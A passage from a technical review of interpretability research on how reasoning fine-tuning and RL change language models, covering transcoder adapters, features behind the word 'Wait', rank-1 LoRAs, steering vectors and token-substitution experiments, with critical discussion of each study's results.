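Σ ‖ĥ_ℓ − h_ℓ‖² / ‖h_ℓ‖²

where h_ℓ belongs to the reasoning model and the sum runs over layers. Dividing by the squared length of h_ℓ keeps layers with long vectors from dominating the sum.

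A small error in the residual stream can still have a large effect if it lies in a direction to which later layers are sensitive. Later adapters might also learn to undo the mistakes of earlier ones, in which case the final output would be right although no adapter matched its own layer. To prevent both, Hu and colleagues add a bridging loss. They run one model up to layer ℓ and pass its residual stream to the remaining layers of the other, in both directions:

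KL(y, reasoning layers after ℓ applied to ĥ_ℓ)

KL(y, replacement layers after ℓ applied to h_ℓ)

This network has 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possible mixtures of original and replaced layers, but the bridging loss covers only those that switch models once. Each training step samples one layer for the switch. The idea comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which describes mixed runs of an ordinary model and one whose weights are mostly zero. Those models needed trained encoders and decoders to translate between their activations, but the adapters don't, because their training already keeps the replacement model's residual stream close to the reasoning model's.

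Hu and colleagues also trained an adapter without the bridging loss. Its residual stream stayed close to the reasoning model's, but its predictions got worse when they replaced only some of the layers, especially the last ones. With the bridging loss, replacing some layers always harmed predictions less than replacing all of them. This suggests that each adapter approximates its own layer and does not depend on later adapters to correct its errors.

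The last loss is the usual L1 penalty on activations, which Hu and colleagues varied to get the five levels of sparsity.

### Faithfulness and its controls

The training text was 50,000 reasoning traces, about 380 million tokens, written by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. DeepSeek had trained the reasoning model being studied on 800,000 samples from other sources, so even a perfect method would probably leave some error. To estimate how much, Hu and colleagues started from the base-MLP hybrid (the reasoning model with the base model's MLPs) and fine-tuned all the MLP weights to match the reasoning model's predictions, without requiring sparsity.

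They then measured top-1 error on 5 million tokens written by the reasoning model. Top-1 error is the share of positions where a model's most probable next token differs from the reasoning model's.

| Model | MLPs | Other parameters | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | base | base | 39.2% |
| Base-MLP hybrid | base | reasoning | 28.5% |
| Adapter, L0 of 0.1 | base plus adapter | reasoning | 13.6% |
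| Adapter, L0 of 10 | base plus adapter | reasoning | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuned MLPs | retrained | reasoning | 8.5% |

The gap between the base model and the fine-tuned MLPs is 30.7 points. The reasoning model's attention and other non-MLP parameters account for 10.7 of them, about a third. The sparsest adapter closes another 14.9 points and the densest closes 19.3, so the densest adapter loses only 0.7 points to sparsity.

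Predicting the next token of a finished text is easier than generating thousands of tokens, where early mistakes affect everything after them. On MATH500, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and AMC 2023 (an easier American competition), answers generated with the adapters were about as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained through fine-tuning. The fine-tuned MLPs fell short by a similar amount, so the remaining gap is probably due more to the training data than to the sparsity.

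The adapters got stuck in repetitive loops more often than the reasoning model. Hu and colleagues cut off a response when a single repeated phrase covered more than a quarter of any 200-token window. They cut off 0.2% of the reasoning model's responses, 3.3% of those from the densest adapter, 8.3% at an L0 of 1.4 and 12.0% at an L0 of 0.1. They cut off 31.6% of the base-MLP hybrid's responses, and 44.3% of its responses on AIME 2025.

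The hybrid's high rate matters because the hybrid tests whether new attention weights alone can make a model reason. If they could, features that describe only the MLPs would miss the main change. The hybrid scored 5.0% on AIME 2025 and 56.0% on MATH500, and its responses averaged about 1,200 tokens. Adding worked examples to the prompt or retraining the normalisation parameters helped little. Hu and colleagues conclude that changes outside the MLPs are not enough to explain the reasoning behaviour.

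But a network with attention from one model and MLPs from another may simply be damaged. Almost a third of the hybrid's responses ended in loops, which also made its answers look shorter because Hu and colleagues counted tokens only up to the cut. The result shows that the new attention needs the new MLPs, but it says little about how well the new MLPs would work with the old attention. The survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues also cites circuit analyses in which distillation produced new attention heads for reasoning.

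### What the adapter's features respond to

Hu and colleagues took 7,000 features, 250 from each layer of the adapter with an L0 of 1.4, and had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify them by the passages that activate them and the tokens they promote. It classified about 48% as general language, such as punctuation and common words, 37% as technical content in mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6% as reasoning. Most of the rest had no clear pattern.

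The technical features can be specific. One is active on the word "symmetries" in discussions of conservation laws in physics, and another on the names of certain rearrangements in organic chemistry. Some reasoning features promote words such as "Wait", some respond to a particular word, and others depend on context. Feature 3624 at layer 8 is active where a calculation seems to show that a problem has no solution, although one exists according to the problem statement. Feature 673 at layer 11 is active where the model generates a question about whether it has reached the final answer.

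The share of features classed as reasoning depends on the category definitions given to GPT-5-mini. Its instructions put "therefore" and "so" under language and "let x be" under technical content. They reserved the reasoning class for behaviour distinctive of reasoning models, such as hedging, self-correction and comments on one's own thinking. A feature that helped the studied model draw a valid conclusion could easily have been classed as language.

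The choice of text probably also raised the technical share, since 71% of the traces concerned mathematics, 21% code and 8% science. But the text does not explain the whole share, because GPT-5-mini classified a smaller share of ordinary MLP neurons as technical. It classified only about 3% of neurons as reasoning in the base model, and about the same in the reasoning model. Both categories are therefore more common among the adapter's features than among the MLP neurons of either model.

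Hu and colleagues infer from a count of features that more of the effect of reasoning fine-tuning comes from added domain knowledge than from mechanisms specific to reasoning, though they call the count a rough proxy. The count is too rough to support that inference because it ignores how often each feature changes the next token. Suppose a dictionary has 90 technical features, each of which changes the next token once in 100,000 tokens, and 10 hesitation features, each of which changes it once in 1,000. Over 100,000 tokens, the technical features make 90 changes and the hesitation features make 1,000, even though 90% of the features are technical. Some changes also affect later text more than others, since a new "Wait" can redirect the next thousand tokens and a new comma usually cannot.

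Hu and colleagues describe ablating only hesitation features and random features. A direct test of the domain-knowledge claim would be to remove all the technical features and measure the loss of accuracy.

It is also uncertain how many of the features would reappear in a second adapter. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that, in late layers, around half of all feature activations came from features that closely copy a single MLP neuron. The remaining features varied more between training runs and were less informative about how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. The MLP's few most active neurons, corrected by one trained linear map, predicted the model's output better than the transcoders did, although they reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns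 therefore seems to make no difference to the model's behaviour.

The last problem should be milder for adapters, because their training uses the model's predictions as well as its activations. The instability could still affect them. Hu and colleagues compare adapters of different sparsity but not adapters that differ only in random seed, so results about individual features are less trustworthy than results about large groups of features.

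### Why the model writes "Wait" after a correct answer

Hu and colleagues used the first problem of the 2025 AIME I to trace one hesitation to its causes. The problem asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. These numbers equal b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. It must also be larger than 16 because b > 9, so it is 28 or 56. Therefore b is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.

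The replacement model, with the adapter at an L0 of 1.4, found both bases after about 1,100 tokens and wrote that their sum is 70. The most probable next token was "Wait".

Hu and colleagues then built an attribution graph, which divides the credit for a prediction among the things that contributed to it. Its nodes are the tokens of the text, the adapter features and the predicted word. The base model's MLPs have no nodes, so if a token affects an adapter feature through a base MLP, that influence is included in the edge between the token and the feature. The graph therefore shows what fine-tuning added and includes the rest of the network only in its edges.

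The largest contributions to "Wait" came from what Hu and colleagues call hesitation output features, whose decoder directions promote hesitation tokens. Very few other adapter features fed into these, and those that did were template features, which are active only on prompt formatting, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. Most of the remaining credit went directly from the text's tokens to the hesitation output features. Some went from earlier hesitation tokens to the new "Wait", which Hu and colleagues attribute to the base model's general tendency to continue a pattern.

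The number 70 contributed almost nothing to the "Wait" that followed it, and no adapter feature in the graph was related to checking the result or to uncertainty about it. Graphs for other cases looked similar, including one in the middle of a solution and one where a typo in the problem seemed to confuse the model. The "Wait" looks more like a learned pattern than a response to a suspected error.

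This does not show that the model had no information about whether its answer was right. Only adapter features get nodes, so a check that the base model's MLPs could already perform would be hidden inside an edge. Such attribution methods also usually hold the attention weights fixed, so they can miss cases in which the answer changes what the model attends to. In their survey, Hu, Gu and colleagues cite studies in which linear classifiers could predict from certain layers whether an answer was correct, and in which this information was closely related to reflection. The adapter does have features that respond to contradictions, such as feature 3624, but they did not contribute here, where there was no contradiction.

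The direct edges from the text suggest that the hesitation output features respond to something the base model already represents, which fits evidence that fine-tuning reuses an existing direction for backtracking. But a check across all the adapter's features complicates this. For a feature active on 1% of inputs, for example, Hu and colleagues applied its encoder direction to the reasoning model's and the base model's activations on the same text, and tested whether the top 1% in each were the same inputs. The overlap was much higher for the reasoning model, so for many features the input pattern is either less clearly present in the base model or present along a somewhat different direction.

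### Removing and adding the hesitation features

A few graphs cannot show how much these two kinds of feature matter over whole responses, so Hu and colleagues used fixed rules to select all of them. They classed a feature as a hesitation output feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promotes most, and found 4,812. They classed a feature as a template feature if at least 80% of its strongest activations were at one fixed position in the prompt format or at the very start of the thinking section, and found 811. Together these 5,623 features make up about 2.4% of the adapter.

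The researchers removed the features from the full adapter to test whether hesitation depends on them. They also added the features to the base-MLP hybrid, with all others switched off, to test whether these features are enough to produce hesitation.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| – without hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| – without either group | 0.5 |
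| Base-MLP hybrid | near 0 |
| – with template features | 0.2 |
| – with hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| – with both groups | 8.2 |

Removing both groups also shortened the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Multiplying the averages gives about 43 uses of "wait" per response before the removal and about two afterwards. Adding or removing as many as 50,000 random features, over a fifth of the adapter, had smaller effects. Hu and colleagues do not describe matching the random features for how often they were active, so they may have been active less often, but there were almost nine times as many of them.

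As Hu and colleagues point out, it is hardly surprising that a model stops writing "wait" without the features that promote the word. The template features are more informative because the rule for selecting them ignores what they promote. If the two groups worked independently, adding both to the hybrid should give a rate of about 1.7, but the rate was 8.2. Template features are active before most of the reasoning begins and can influence later tokens only through attention. They seem to act as a setting that makes the rest of the network write in the reasoning style. In the comparison of Gemma with its chat version, about 40% of the chat-exclusive features were also active mainly on template tokens.

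The rate of 8.2 is also higher than the full adapter's 5.5. Adding about 5,000 more features that are active just before hesitation tokens brought the rate down to the normal level without changing response length. Hu and colleagues suggest that these extra features vary the model's phrasing, so that it does not begin every new thought with "wait".

The two groups of features are sufficient to make the hybrid write "wait" and give longer responses. Hu and colleagues do not report the hybrid's accuracy with only these features added, so it is unclear whether they are also sufficient to improve its answers. If accuracy had stayed the same as without the features while the hybrid wrote "wait" more often than the full adapter, that would have been strong evidence that hesitation alone does not improve reasoning.

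Removing the 5,623 features cut response length by more than half on all four benchmarks (from 7,200 to 3,200 tokens on AMC 2023, for example). Accuracy did not change on MATH500, AMC 2023 or GPQA Diamond, but it fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025.

The drop on AIME 2025 is hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues ran each of the 30 problems ten times, so the number of correct responses fell from about 78 to 60 out of 300. If the responses were independent, this difference would be about 1.8 standard errors. Ten attempts at the same problem are not independent evidence about other problems, so the uncertainty for AIME problems in general is probably larger. But AIME 2025 is also the hardest of the mathematics benchmarks, where a first approach fails most often and a second can help most. If hesitation occasionally leads to useful backtracking, we would expect a real loss there and none on the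 easier sets.

Galichin and colleagues found that accuracy fell on all three of their benchmarks when they banned ten such words. The two results are compatible because a ban leaves the model's internal state unchanged and blocks its usual expression, while removing the features makes the model less likely to hesitate.

Hu and colleagues also suppressed the features in the reasoning model itself. This model has no adapter to remove features from, so they added copies of the features with reversed decoder directions. Full-strength copies made the text incoherent, so the researchers used half strength. Responses again became shorter, and accuracy fell slightly more than it had with the adapter. The features therefore describe something in the reasoning model and not just in its approximation, although the need for half strength shows that the match is imperfect.

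The adapters do not capture two parts of the network. The first is everything outside the MLPs, which accounts for about a third of the difference in next-token predictions and carries the influence of the template features to later tokens. The second is the computation in the base model's MLPs, where any inherited ability to check a result would be. Hu and colleagues also studied only one pair of models. The reasoning model in that pair was distilled, so it may just be imitating its teacher when it writes "wait" with no visible error.

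### Making the fine-tuning itself small

Another way to get a readable difference is to restrict the training so that it can change very little. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, did this for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns only a small addition to it, which *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) writes as

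W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where α sets the scale and the rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a. For an input x, and leaving out the scale, the addition contributes

(a · x) b

It always writes along the direction b, scaled by a · x. For example, if a = (1, 0), b = (0, 2) and x = (3, 5), then a · x = 3 and the contribution is (0, 6).

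Ward and colleagues put such an addition on all seven weight matrices in each of the model's 64 layers, three in the MLP and four in attention. The whole change to the model's processing at a token can therefore be described with 448 numbers, one per matrix. This adapter is itself the fine-tuning, whereas the transcoder adapters approximate an existing reasoning model. The rank-1 adapter has less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model. They trained it by distillation on 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces, and for comparison they fine-tuned all the weights of a second copy of the model. They also tested the rank-1 adapter with either its attention parts or its MLP parts switched off.

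| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 23.3% | 83.4% | 49.0% |
| Rank-1 adapter | 50.0% | 91.0% | 58.1% |
| – without attention parts | 36.7% | 90.0% | 51.5% |
| – without MLP parts | 13.3% | 84.4% | 50.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.0% | 92.2% | 59.1% |

The rank-1 adapter recovered 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning on AIME 2024, 86% on MATH500 and 90% on GPQA Diamond. It fell short of full fine-tuning by three, six and two questions respectively, so these percentages are rough. An adapter this small has little room for new knowledge or procedures, so most of what the adapted model does must come from abilities the original model already had.

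Ward and colleagues conclude that the MLP parts contribute most, which agrees with the poor performance of the base-MLP hybrid. The difference between switching off the MLP parts and switching off the attention parts is clear on AIME 2024 and MATH500. On GPQA Diamond it is two questions out of 198, and switching off either part removes most of the gain, so attention matters more than the hybrid's failure might suggest. Neither study tested new MLPs with old attention. The version without attention parts comes closest, and it kept about half of the gain on AIME 2024.

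Each of the 448 numbers is large when the input resembles the direction a, so it works as a detector. One of them responds to "Wait" and the punctuation around it. But overall, the numbers are no easier to interpret than MLP neurons. GPT-5-mini rated only 22% of the numbers as having a single clear meaning.

To separate the mixed meanings, Ward and colleagues trained an SAE on all 448 numbers together, with an average of 16 features active per token. After they discarded features that were never active, about 2,000 remained, of which 62% had a single clear meaning. These included features for "Hmm" in reflective passages, "is" as a statement of equality in definitions, and the formula for the volume of a sphere. By total activation, the features mostly concerned mathematical symbols, numbers, formatting and phrases that direct the reasoning. The same model wrote each label and judged its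 clarity, without the test on new passages that Hu and colleagues used for their adapter. A rarely active feature can also look clear from its strongest examples more easily than a number that is almost never zero.

These labels describe what the adapter detects, but not how it then affects the model. Ward and colleagues tried to test this by steering along the learned directions, but the results were inconclusive. They needed more than 50 times the normal activation to see any effect, and at that strength the model tended to write "Wait" and backtrack. The backtracking may therefore have been a reaction to the disturbance itself rather than an effect of the particular directions.

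Labelling the rank-1 adapter's activations also doesn't show how the original network turns the adapter's small additions into long solutions. And the adapted model differs from the one that full fine-tuning produces. Training so few parameters favours changes that trigger existing mechanisms, and 1,000 traces, about 10 million tokens, provide little data for learning new ones. Full fine-tuning on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples could have added mechanisms that no rank-1 adapter would contain.

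## Moving directions and decisions between the two models

A list of differences between two models does not show which differences affect what the models write. Researchers can test this by moving something from one model into the other. Adding adapter features to the base-MLP hybrid was one such test, but researchers have also moved much smaller things, such as a single direction or a few tokens.

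### A backtracking direction from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, searched the activations of Llama-3.1-8B for a direction that controls backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They did not use a sparse dictionary. The distilled model wrote 300 reasoning traces, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Both models then read the same traces, and the researchers computed a steering vector from each model's residual stream:

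v = mean activation shortly before backtracking − mean activation at comparable positions overall

"Shortly before" means 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually at the start of the previous sentence. Vectors from these positions worked better than vectors from the backtracking itself. Layer 10 of 32 gave the best results.

The vector computed from the base model's activations was about as effective as the one from the distilled model's own activations at making the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" more often. Neither vector had this effect in the base model. Their cosine similarity is about 0.74, which is high for vectors with thousands of entries. Some similarity is expected, though, because the distilled model started as a copy of the base model and both read the same text.

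A vector could make a model write "wait" by directly raising that word's score. To test this, Ward and colleagues passed the vectors through the matrix that produces next-token scores. The layer-10 vector from the base model did not promote "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers promoted these words but were less effective for steering. They also tried vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem, the average activation, a scaled-up copy of the current activation, and random noise. All had much less effect than the backtracking vector, although noise noticeably increased the use of "Wait" while the text stayed coherent. The noise result fits a suspicion from other steering experiments that some reasoning models react to a disturbance by backtracking.

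Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reuses an existing representation. The base model already distinguishes passages that lead to backtracking from other passages, and the distilled model's later layers have learned to respond to the difference. In their survey, Hu, Gu and colleagues go further and infer from the result that base models already have certain reasoning abilities. The experiment does not support that inference, because the direction failed to produce backtracking in the base model.

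The asymmetry could arise even if fine-tuning built no new circuit for backtracking. The measure counts only "wait" and "hmm", so it would miss doubt that the base model expressed in other words. The direction may also affect the base model only when the model is already writing in the style of a chain of thought. In the base-MLP hybrid, hesitation features were far more effective when combined with prompt-format features. Researchers could test both explanations by having the base model continue a half-finished trace from the distilled model, steering it from there, and judging whether it tries another approach.

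The vector also only partly explains when backtracking occurs. Its direction appears in the distilled model's activations at many ordinary tokens, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that act together, and they describe their result as an existence proof from a single pair of models.

The direction may represent the model's confidence in its current result. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines points where a model proposes an answer partway through its chain of thought. In every model tested, the next word was a backtracking word at least half the time. Steering along a confidence direction changed the probability of a backtracking word, and on nearly all datasets the change was larger than when steering along a direction for commitment to an answer.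 Comparing the confidence direction with Ward and colleagues' vector in the same model would show whether the two are related.

### A vector for each kind of reasoning step

Venhoff and colleagues tried to cover all kinds of reasoning steps, not just backtracking, with a steered base model. The base model generates the text, and the reasoning model processes this text to determine when to add a steering vector. The weights do not change, so the experiment tests whether the base model can already carry out the steps.

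The researchers first used SAEs to sort reasoning steps into categories. The reasoning models answered 12,102 exam questions from a range of subjects, producing about 430,000 sentences. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained TopK SAEs with between 5 and 50 features, at most three of them active per sentence. With so few features, each has to cover a broad group of sentences, so the SAE works as a clustering method. OpenAI's o4-mini named the groups from example sentences, typically with names like "Problem Decomposition", "Numeric Computation" and "Metacognitive Self-Prompts". Between 10 and 20 categories seemed enough for most models.

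A person who had not seen o4-mini's names for the 15 categories of one model wrote their own labels. Eight labels matched, six partly matched and one did not. The person tended to name the subject, such as "Calculate physical properties", while o4-mini named a kind of reasoning, such as "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues consider the result strong support for their categories, but it also suggests that some categories could group sentences by subject rather than by reasoning step.

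Another reason to doubt that the categories are distinct is that the SAEs' decoder directions were nearly parallel in most configurations. The researchers therefore had a language model judge from the descriptions whether categories differed. This similarity between directions may also make the high stability of their 15-feature SAE less impressive. Two features from different training runs counted as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.7, which is easy to reach if all the directions are similar.

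An SAE feature can describe a group of sentences without being able to cause them, so Venhoff and colleagues trained separate steering vectors in the base model. In the revised version of their method, the base model reads a solution by the reasoning model. Wherever its most probable next token differs from the actual one, the SAE assigns a category c to that position, and training adjusts the category's vector V_c to make the actual token more probable. A small network learns how strongly to steer, given the base model's activation h:

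h′ = h + α(h, c) V_c

When the steered base model later solves a problem, the reasoning model processes each token as it appears. Steering occurs only where the two models predict different next tokens, and the SAE selects the category from the reasoning model's activation.

One example problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, answered incorrectly. With steering at about 12% of tokens, it first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer, 17. The six categories used in this response concern calculating, decomposing the problem and proposing answers. None is named after checking or backtracking, so the base model may have produced the self-correction without a vector made for it.

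### How much accuracy the steered base model recovers

The main result is the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

share recovered = (steered − base) / (reasoning − base)

The table shows the results from the first version of the study, published in October 2025. All figures are percentages.

| Base model | Reasoning model | MATH500, base | MATH500, steered | MATH500, reasoning | Gap recovered, MATH500 | Gap recovered, GSM8K | Tokens steered, MATH500 |
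|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18 | – | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 4 | 56 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58 | 65 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57 | 82 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91 | 58 | 12 |

The share of the gap recovered varies widely, from 4% to 91% on MATH500. Some of the GSM8K figures mean little because the two models were almost equally good. The 82%, for example, is 1.8 of 2.2 percentage points. The smallest pair had no gap to close because the reasoning model scored lower than its base. The scores are also noisy, with Qwen2.5-32B at 59.4% in one row and 63.4% in another on the same benchmark.

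The revised version, published at ICML 2026, adds four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained with RL from Qwen2.5 base models. In this version, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for RL-trained models but only about 11% for distilled ones, although it acted on more tokens in the distilled pairs (12% to 23% on MATH500, compared with 5% to 12% in the Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs). The 91% in the first version came from QwQ-32B, which that version describes as RL-trained and the revised version describes as trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RL.

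Venhoff and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that RL mainly teaches a model when to use its existing abilities, while distillation adds something steering cannot supply. But the vectors may have been trained on too little of the distilled models' reasoning. The training solutions stopped at 2,048 tokens, about half the average length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses on MATH500, so they would have included few examples of the later stages, where checking and changes of approach are common.

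### The reasoning model's part in the result

A trained reasoning model processes every token the steered base model generates and influences what comes next. In the first version, the researchers tried several steering strengths at each position and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. This procedure can transfer what the reasoning model has learned about what to write, as well as when to take a certain kind of step.

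An ablation experiment with Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B on MATH500 gives a partial answer. The first version used the category vectors plus a general vector, trained on random samples of reasoning text to capture overall habits such as writing in the first person.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector plus random directions | 77.2% |
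| General vector plus randomly chosen categories | 77.8% |
| General vector plus categories chosen by the reasoning model | 84.4% |

The general vector alone produced 13.4 of the 21 points gained. Choosing the right category instead of a random one added 6.6 points, just under a third of the gain. With 500 problems, this effect is probably real, but most of the improvement did not depend on which kind of step the reasoning model selected. Venhoff and colleagues interpret the random-category result as proof that timing is crucial, but strictly it tests the choice of category, not timing.

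They also argue that steering could not be determining the answers, because 15 vectors carry too little information to control the tokens across hundreds of problems. But a rough calculation shows that steering could carry far more information than an answer needs. If it acts on 12% of the tokens in a 500-token solution, the choice of positions can carry up to about 265 bits, and the choice among 15 categories at those 60 positions another 234. A three-digit answer needs only 10 bits. Nothing suggests that the models transmit answers this way, but the small number of vectors does not rule it out.

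A stronger test would remove the reasoning model after training and have a small classifier choose when to steer and which category to use, based only on the base model's activations. If accuracy stayed high, the base model would need only a simple controller. If accuracy fell to the level of the general vector, the controller would need much of what the reasoning model has learned.

### A policy may not be a feature

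Steering the base model is a constructive form of model diffing. The researchers add parts to the base model until it behaves like the reasoning model, rather than breaking the difference between the two models into features. The parts they had to add are a description of that difference.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that this approach can reveal changes that a sparse dictionary would miss. If RL mainly changes how a model coordinates its steps, then it teaches the model a policy, a rule for choosing the next step based on the state of the solution. Such a rule may not decompose into linear features. Suppose a model solves a yes-or-no problem by two methods and should check its work only if the answers differ. No weighted sum of the two answers with a single threshold can separate the cases where they differ from the cases where they match. The reasoning model could have the same features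 for the two answers as the base model, and only the rule that combines them would be new.

In this example, an MLP can compute whether the answers disagree and then write the result along one direction, which a dictionary could find as a feature for "check needed". So a nonlinear policy can still have linear outputs. Transcoder adapters capture most of the change in MLP behaviour with very few active features, though this result is only for a distilled model. The argument gives a better reason to doubt that every difference will appear as a new decoder direction than to conclude that dictionaries cannot describe the policy at all.

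### Inserting the RL model's tokens

Researchers can also transfer decisions without steering vectors, by replacing individual tokens. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* does this with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained only with RL, on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Both models read the text so far. If their most probable next tokens differ, the method uses the RL model's token. Otherwise, it samples from the base model. About 4% of the tokens came from the RL model. The table shows average accuracy on a single attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

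| Condition | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| – starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| – starting with "Alright", with its own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| – with the RL model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| – with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Replacing 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the single-attempt gain. On MATH500, the same method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models. These figures are less surprising given that the two models already had the same most probable token at the other 96% of positions. If both models always chose their most probable token, the mixed text would be identical to the RL model's.

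*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that replacing 1–4% of tokens matches the RL model's accuracy exactly. An exact match is expected by construction, because the experiment used deterministic generation and corrected every disagreement. The small share of replaced tokens shows that the models rarely differ, but the differences could still be hard to learn.

The conditions that withhold the RL model's token are more informative because they separate the effect of where to intervene from the effect of which token to write. Starting with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, produced about a third of the gain on its own. Having the base model commit to its own top token at the points of disagreement added 1.5 points, and using the RL model's tokens there added another 3.7, so the choice of token mattered more than the choice of where to intervene.

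The base model also contains much of the information about where the important positions are. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a classifier that used mainly measures of the base model's confidence could identify the 10% of positions where RL had changed the next-token probabilities most. It ranked a position from this group above one outside it 97% to 98% of the time. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* reports that replacing tokens where the base model is uncertain works about as well as replacing them wherever the two models disagree, provided the replacements come from the RL model. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), disagreements also tend to occur where the base model is uncertain, often early and at tokens involved in planning the next step. That study compares a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a reasoning model of 8 billion, so some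 of the disagreement is due to size.

The base model is already uncertain at many of the right moments but fails to make the right choice there, which does not quite fit the claim that reasoning models learn "when". The disagreement is partly about what "when" means, since Venhoff and colleagues include choosing the next kind of step. But most of the replaced tokens do not obviously start a new kind of step. In 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait".

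Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's accuracy by more than half, and inserting it after an "Alright" opening cut accuracy to 0.3%. The RL model often writes "Wait", so the word's benefit must depend on where it appears and what follows. The transfer also works in reverse. *Sparse but Critical* reports that putting a small share of the base model's tokens into the RL model's responses lowers accuracy to the base model's level, and sometimes below it.

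### Whether training only elicits what is there

The main evidence for the elicitation view, that RL only makes existing solutions more likely, is that base models catch up with RL models when given many attempts. This also happened in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, where the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts and the RL model solved 61.4%. But the base model using tokens from the RL model solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RL model is statistically significant, and its lead over the base model alone falls just short of significance. The RL model's decisions can therefore be useful on problems it does not solve itself, perhaps because the mixed responses are more varied. As the paper acknowledges, this does not prove that RL created new solutions, since no finite number of attempts shows everything a model can produce.

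A more direct test is to control how often the base model shows a behaviour before RL begins. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) does this in two small experiments. In one, the model had to produce a particular film quotation. In the other, it had to solve a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both sets include (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

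The researchers compared a sparse reward, given only for complete success, with a dense reward that also gave partial credit. For the quotation, partial credit depended on how closely the output matched it. For the AIME problem, a language model gave credit for reaching any of five parts of a known solution. They also used supervised training to make the correct answer more common in one copy of the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and to suppress it in another. The table shows how often each copy solved the AIME problem in 128 attempts.

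| Starting model | Before RL | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer made more common | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Answer suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the dense reward, the unmodified model improved from about 5 correct attempts out of 128 to 118 out of 128. Some of its solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution. In the quotation experiment, Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and reached 10% with the sparse reward and nearly 50% with the dense one. Clay and colleagues conclude that RL can teach behaviours that are almost absent from the base model, and that the limits reported by Yue and others are due to sparse rewards.

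The experiments support a narrower claim, because a model that solves a problem in 4% of attempts can already solve it, and would count as able to in a test with many attempts. When the starting rate was zero, the dense reward also produced no correct answers, although the model earned more partial credit. Other factors besides the starting rate also affect how well sparse rewards work. Training raised the rate at which Qwen2-7B produced the quotation from 3.5% to 99.9%, whereas success on the AIME problem began at a similar rate but stalled at 10%.

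The dense reward also gave the model a lot of information about how to solve the problem, and the model was tested on the same problem it was trained on. A high score could therefore reflect a memorised answer accompanied by plausible steps. Testing the model on the same equation with different coefficients would show whether it had learned a method.

Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat elicitation as a general property of training. RL that rewards only correct final answers can build only on a model's occasional successes, but distillation doesn't have this limit. This may be one reason the steered base models came much closer to the RL-trained models than to the distilled ones.

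## From a feature difference to an explanation of behaviour

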